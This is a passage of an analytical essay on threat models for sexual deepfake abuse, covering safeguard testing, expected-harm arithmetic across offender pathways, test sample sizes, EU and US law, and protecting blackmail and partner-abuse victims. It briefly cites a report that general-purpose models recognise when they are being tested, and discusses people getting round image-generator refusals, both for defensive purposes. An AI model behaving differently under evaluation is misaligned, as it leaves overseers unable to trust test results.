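Testing is most restricted when it concerns sexual images of children. In Britain it is an offence to make a realistic one, even with AI, so a tester whose prompt gets past a safeguard could break the law. Britain's plan to let designated authorities test models should help, but other researchers will still have to stop before a system produces anything. They can check whether a product refuses a written request, or study demand, as Bouchaud and Semenzin did by answering every request with an error message. Neither method shows what a model would produce if its first safeguard failed. A company that reports no failures involving children should therefore say whether it was able to test for them.

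Qiwei and colleagues decided against testing with photographs of real adults, even with their consent, because the resulting pictures could still harm the people in them. Using AI-generated adults avoids this risk, and testers can check with face-matching software whether an edited picture still resembles the original. But none of these invented people are famous, so testers can't use them to learn whether a filter protects famous people better than others. Testers could look for that difference by requesting harmless pictures of real people that the product also restricts, although a filter for those may not work the same way as one for nudity.

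Laboratory results may also make models look safer than they are. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. It is less clear that this affects a simple image editor, since it may receive only a picture and an instruction.

Even a perfect result applies only to the system tested. In *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, Ding and Suresh (2025) counted nearly 200 nudification programs, in addition to freely available face-swapping models. If one company's generator refused every abusive request, a boy who wanted a picture of a classmate could try another program. The refusal would still be useful, since some boys would give up. To find out how many, researchers would need to track what people do after a refusal, which a test of the generator doesn't measure.

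## When a threat model should separate motives and victim groups

A company that knows how people get round its image generator's refusals still has to decide which weakness to fix first. Counting the attacks that each fix would stop works well if all the attacks do about the same amount of damage, but it can lead the company to choose the wrong fix if they don't.

### Adding up harm across pathways

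The expected harm from a system is the total over all its abuse pathways, each with its own motive, victims and means:

expected harm = sum over pathways of (attempts × success rate × average severity)

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply this formula to cyberattacks and biological weapons. They count only the harm that AI adds, subtracting the harm attackers would have done without it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends a separate model for each scenario, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. That split would be useful for synthetic media too. Banning one of five blackmailers who make 20 attempts each could prevent nearly 20 attempts if it happens early, but with 100 jealous boyfriends who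 make one attempt each, a ban will usually come too late.

The formula's results are only as reliable as its inputs. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological risk too limited to support a numerical estimate, and they call their cyberattack values illustrative. The evidence on sexual deepfakes also has large gaps, so an invented example shows the arithmetic most clearly.

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts in a year to create sexual deepfakes with one product. Strangers trying out the software make 900 of the attempts, and people who want to hurt a former partner make the other 100. The product stops most of the strangers, but the former partners often succeed because they can give a convincing account of the victim's consent.

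| | Strangers (pathway A) | Former partners (pathway B) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Success rate | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| Successful attacks | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Average severity per attempt, if it succeeds | 5 | 20 | 6.5 |
| Expected harm | 450 | 1,200 | 1,650 |

The company can afford one new safeguard. Halving the strangers' success rate would prevent 45 successful attacks and 225 units of harm, while halving the former partners' rate would prevent 30 attacks and 600 units of harm. The first safeguard would cut the overall attack success rate from 15% to 10.5%, and the second would cut it to 12%, so a team that looked at the overall rate would wrongly choose the first. The safeguard against former partners would prevent more harm for the money even if it cost two and a half times as much.

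### What the averages leave out

Someone who had only the averages would estimate the harm as 1,000 × 15% × 6.5 = 975, which misses about two fifths of the true total. The estimate is too low because attacks succeed most often where they do the most damage. Covariance measures this tendency of two quantities to rise and fall together:

covariance = average of (success rate × severity) − (average success rate × average severity)

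In the example this is 1.65 − 0.975 = 0.675. Over 1,000 attempts it comes to 675, exactly the harm that the averages missed. The full formula is therefore:

expected harm = attempts × (average success rate × average severity + covariance)

The uniform estimate is correct when the covariance is zero. With only two pathways, that happens if they have the same success rate or the same severity. The averages can also overestimate the harm. If the strangers succeeded 60% of the time and the former partners 10%, the true harm would be 2,900 and the averages would give 3,575.

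Nobody has measured this covariance for sexual deepfakes. Partner abuse probably raises it, because a man who knows his wife's passcode and her mother's phone number may find it easier both to defeat a safeguard and to hurt his wife. Sexual images of children may lower it if companies apply their strongest filters to the material they consider worst.

Averaging severity over the 150 successful attacks, instead of the 1,000 attempts, gives 11 units per attack and the correct total of 150 × 11 = 1,650. But an analyst who used this average would still choose the wrong safeguard. If every prevented attack counted as 11 units, the safeguard against strangers would appear to prevent 495 units and the one against former partners 330.

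Even a covariance of zero doesn't guarantee the right choice. Suppose both pathways have a success rate of 15%, with 700 attempts by strangers and 300 by former partners. The averages give the correct total harm, but halving the strangers' success rate still prevents more attacks (52.5 against 22.5), while halving the former partners' success rate prevents more harm (450 units against 262.5).

Terrorism analysts had this argument years ago, when American officials were using a formula that multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence to decide which infrastructure to protect. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignored correlations between the three. When a critic complained that such objections relied on toy examples, Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied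 that one small counterexample can disprove a general claim, and that the missing correlations can reverse a ranking. If a second product had 1,000 attempts, a 15% success rate and a severity of 8 in every case, its harm would be 1,200. The averages would rank it as more dangerous than the first product (975), although the first is really worse (1,650).

Brown and Cox are right about the logic, but a toy example can't show how often averages mislead people in practice. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) describes breaking risk down into threat, vulnerability and consequence as suitable in principle. The two positions can be reconciled by multiplying the three factors separately for each pathway, which captures the correlation between pathways. Analysts have to stop splitting pathways at some point, so some correlation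 will remain within each one. For example, a few former partners are violent, but most are not.

### How wrong the severity scores can be

Cox also objected that numbers of this kind are subjective and ambiguous. The severity scores of 5 and 20 are certainly open to dispute.

Choosing between safeguards often doesn't require an exact harm score. The safeguard against former partners prevents 30 attacks and the one against strangers prevents 45, so the first is better if a former partner's attack does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a stranger's (45 ÷ 30). Someone who estimates the ratio at 2 and someone who estimates it at 10 would both choose the first. If reasonable estimates range from 1.2 to 3, the team can't tell from the model which safeguard is better, and should say so instead of reporting a single number.

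A team that only counts successful attacks is still making a judgement about severity, because it treats them all as equally harmful. This is harder to defend than a rough estimate when one victim lives with the offender and another will never hear of the picture.

### Groups that a model stereotypes or misses

A description of typical victims can easily become a stereotype. Most teenagers who report sextortion to hotlines are boys, but many girls and young women face financial demands too. A moderator who expects boys may take longer to recognise the same threat against a girl. It is safer to define the pathway by what the offender does, such as demanding money before a deadline, because a moderator can see that in the messages without guessing anything about the victim.

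Groups that nobody thought of are a more serious problem, because the formula counts their harm as zero. Suppose the product in the example also attracted 20 attempts a year to expose men as gay, with a 50% success rate and a severity of 30. That pathway would add 2% to the attempts but 18% to the harm. General surveys could easily miss it, because they include few LGBTQ+ people. A threat model can allow for such gaps by having someone regularly read the cases that fit no category, and by including basic protection that doesn't depend on belonging to a listed group.

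Collecting more data about victims can also put them at risk. If a company recorded people's sexuality or ethnicity to check whether its safeguards were fair, a leak of those records could hurt them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lets companies process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. Testers can often check an image generator with pictures of AI-generated adults, so a company would seldom have a good reason to collect pictures of real people. For most AI systems, the regulation allows companies to use sensitive data to address bias but does not require them to.

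### Offenders who change their plans

A safeguard may also move abuse elsewhere instead of preventing it. Cox criticised analysts who assign a fixed probability to an attack by an intelligent opponent. He recommended working out the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one.

Motive is useful here because it suggests what an offender will change. If a social network makes teenagers' accounts hard to reach, a blackmailer may start contacting 19-year-olds, and a company that counted only victims under 18 would record a success. A man who wants to hurt his former wife won't pick another woman, but he may well pick another image generator. In the example, suppose that some of the former partners whom the safeguard stops go on to succeed elsewhere. The safeguard would still do more good than the one against strangers, even if no strangers went elsewhere, as long as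 fewer than 62.5% of those former partners did so:

600 × (1 − 0.625) = 225

Nobody knows the real percentage. Ding and colleagues compare current efforts to whack-a-mole, because when one model or app disappears, another replaces it. They want researchers to study the indirect effects of each measure.

More fundamentally, Brown and Cox doubted that analysts can produce useful probabilities about attackers who know things the analysts don't. That doubt applies to an individual former husband, who knows his victim far better than any company does. It is less of a concern for sextortion, which, unlike terrorism, is common enough that a company can change one safeguard and watch what blackmailers do next.

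### How many tests a small group needs

Every extra division of a threat model makes testing more expensive. If a safeguard fails with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of passing all 300 tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A team that sees no failures in 300 tests can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. For *n* tests with no failures, this upper limit is about 3 ÷ *n*, which gives 10% for 30 tests.

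Suppose a team wants that assurance for every combination of four motives and eight victim groups. It would need 300 requests for each of the 32 combinations, or 9,600 in total. If it spread its original 300 requests evenly, each combination would get about nine, and nine passes would show only that the failure rate is probably below 28%.

Software can easily send 9,600 requests, but the tests must be independent. If a team rewords each of 30 requests ten times and the rewording never changes the result, it has effectively run only 30 tests. Writing thousands of realistic, different requests takes time, as does checking the grades by hand.

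The team can run fewer tests by starting with 60 of each combination, or 1,920 in all. If a safeguard fails at least 5% of the time for some combination, 60 tests have about a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. The team can then run its remaining tests on the combinations that failed and on those where a failure would be most harmful. It can also merge groups when it has no reason to expect the safeguard to work differently for them, although the merged average could hide a high failure rate for one group.

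More money won't always make it possible to test for sexual images of children, because the law restricts who may do so. The EU regulation leaves room for legitimate compliance testing, but only where national law provides a defence. A company may therefore have less evidence about these failures than about any others, even though preventing them is its highest priority.

### Limiting harm to the worst-affected group

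A company could limit the harm to the worst-off group instead of reducing the total. It might set a maximum expected harm per member of any group or, more simply, promise that no group's attack success rate will exceed 5%. The simpler version needs no severity scores, and it would reveal a group with no protection even when the average success rate is low. In the example, the company would focus on attacks by former partners, which succeed 60% of the time.

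It is also better than requiring equal success rates for every group, because a company could meet that requirement by letting more strangers through, which would help nobody.

However, the rule can put a small harm ahead of a much larger one. Suppose a further pathway has only ten attempts a year, a success rate of 70% and a severity of 5, so its expected harm is 35 units. Under the rule, the company would fix this pathway first, while former partners went on causing 1,200 units. Some people would accept this because they think those with the least protection have the strongest claim to help. That is a reasonable moral view, but the company should know that following it means leaving the larger harm until later.

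Chance can also decide which group looks worst. If 20 groups get 30 tests each, and the true failure rate is 5% in all of them, there is about a 70% chance that at least one group will show four or more failures, a rate of 13% or higher. Before rebuilding a safeguard, the team should run a new set of tests on the group with the highest failure rate.

I would use this rule to set a minimum standard for every group that the company can test properly, then divide the rest of the budget according to expected harm.

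### Where one rule for everyone is enough

Severity scores are unnecessary when a safeguard reduces the harm from every pathway by the same proportion. A general refusal that halved success among both strangers and former partners would prevent half of all the harm, whatever the scores were. In the example, that is 825 units, more than either targeted safeguard could prevent. To choose between two such safeguards, a company needs to know only which one blocks a larger share of attempts.

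Some rules don't need to distinguish between motives. The EU's new ban on nudification systems, for example, applies whether the customer wants revenge, money or amusement. It has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Companies may not supply a system intended for this, or one that foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation's preamble mentions women in particular, but the ban protects men equally.

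The ban still has gaps that affect some victims more than others. It doesn't cover partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or sexual activity, so many of the bikini pictures from the Grok episode would be outside it. It also wouldn't cover videos of kissing and hugging, like those a former boyfriend sent to a Bangladeshi woman's husband, if someone made similar ones in Europe without consent.

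A uniform rule can also affect groups unequally. Suppose a ban removed the easiest apps and cut strangers' success by 60%, but former partners tried harder and their success fell by only 10%. The ban would prevent 60 of the 150 successful attacks, or 40%, but only 390 of the 1,650 units of harm, or 24%. That would still be a large benefit from a single law, but it would also be a reason to measure the effect on former partners' victims separately before concluding that the ban had solved 40% of the problem.

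Enforcement has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day into the ban, that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, though it is too soon to judge the law. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* quotes a national regulator as saying that the practical arrangements were not yet fully defined. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend the rules to pages that advertise nudification tools beside a politician's portrait, and to the misuse of open-weight models. They would measure success by how much abuse the EU prevents rather than how many pictures websites remove.

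The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) deals with pictures that already exist. Within 48 hours of a victim's request, websites must remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The victim doesn't have to explain why anyone posted it. The FTC (2026) began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026. Hindi (2026) reports in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* that a website that fails to comply may have to pay $53,088 for each violation.

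Hindi also describes an audit in which X removed AI-generated nudes far more quickly when the researchers reported them as copyright violations than when they reported them under its nudity policy. Copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, so it may help a woman if the altered photo was a selfie but not if a friend took it. A duty that applies to every victim removes that arbitrary difference.

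Congress did distinguish between victims in the criminal part of the Act, where it set these maximum prison terms:

| | Adult victim | Victim under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real intimate image or a realistic fake | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a realistic fake | 18 months | 30 months |

The lower penalties for threats with fakes are hard to justify by the harm to the victim, since a boy may be just as frightened of a convincing fake as of a real image. The Act also treats motive differently depending on the victim's age. Publishing a fake of an adult can be an offence if it causes harm, even if the offender meant it as a joke. When the victim is a minor, prosecutors must show that the offender intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse someone sexually. A boy who publishes a fake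 of another minor can therefore argue under this Act that he was only joking, which may not help someone who publishes a fake of an adult colleague. Laws on child sexual abuse material may still apply to the boy.

### Interrupting extortion

Removal can't help a blackmail victim whose picture nobody has posted. Protecting him requires looking at the steps in the crime.

Anterola and colleagues multiply probabilities when an attacker has to complete several steps, and combine them differently when any one of several routes will do. Both situations arise in blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer can use either of two image generators, and each gives him what he wants 80% of the time. He will get a picture from at least one of them with probability:

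1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96%

If one company improves its refusals until its generator helps him only 10% of the time, his chance of getting a picture falls only from 96% to 82%. But he also has to reach the victim and persuade him to pay. If those steps succeed 50% and 20% of the time, the better refusals lower his overall chance of payment from 9.6% to 8.2%. A social network that halved his chance of reaching the victim would instead lower it to 4.8%.

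The calculation assumes that the generators fail independently, which is optimistic, because someone skilled enough to get past one may also be good at getting past the other. It also counts only payment as success. In the original case, 48% of attempts end with a frightened victim, and stopping every payment would not change that number. A bank or gift-card seller that interrupts the payment can usually prevent only the loss, while preventing contact prevents the fear as well.

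People who receive threats also need help they can trust. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) announced that a federal court had temporarily halted the activities of a firm that the agency accused of misleading sextortion victims into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. Frightened people who want quick help are likely customers for such a firm. Social networks could reduce this danger by directing users to a free, official service as soon as they report a threat.

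### Helping someone abused by a partner

Removal is also a weak defence against a former partner who sends pictures directly to people the victim knows. The Take It Down Act excludes email, and a removal request must include enough information for the website to find the image. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* points out that much of this material circulates in private groups, through disappearing messages that victims can't see.

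A victim who does find the picture may hesitate to report it. The Act requires her to give contact details, and if her partner reads her email, he could learn from the website's reply that she reported it. The Act also allows an authorised person to make the request for her, so an adviser at a domestic violence charity could use a safer address. She may also want to keep a dated record of the post before the website removes it, in case she needs evidence for the police or a court.

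If the website misses the deadline, she can report it to the FTC, as the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. Suing the offender is more complicated because the Act gives victims no express right to sue, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*. A 2022 law lets victims sue over real images, but whether it also covers fakes is unsettled. For a woman whose former husband has fabricated pictures of her, that uncertainty could matter more than the speed of removal.

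The website could solve part of this by asking on its reporting form whether the offender might be able to read her messages. Her answer need not affect whether the website removes the picture, but if she says yes, staff would agree on a safe way to contact her before sending anything.
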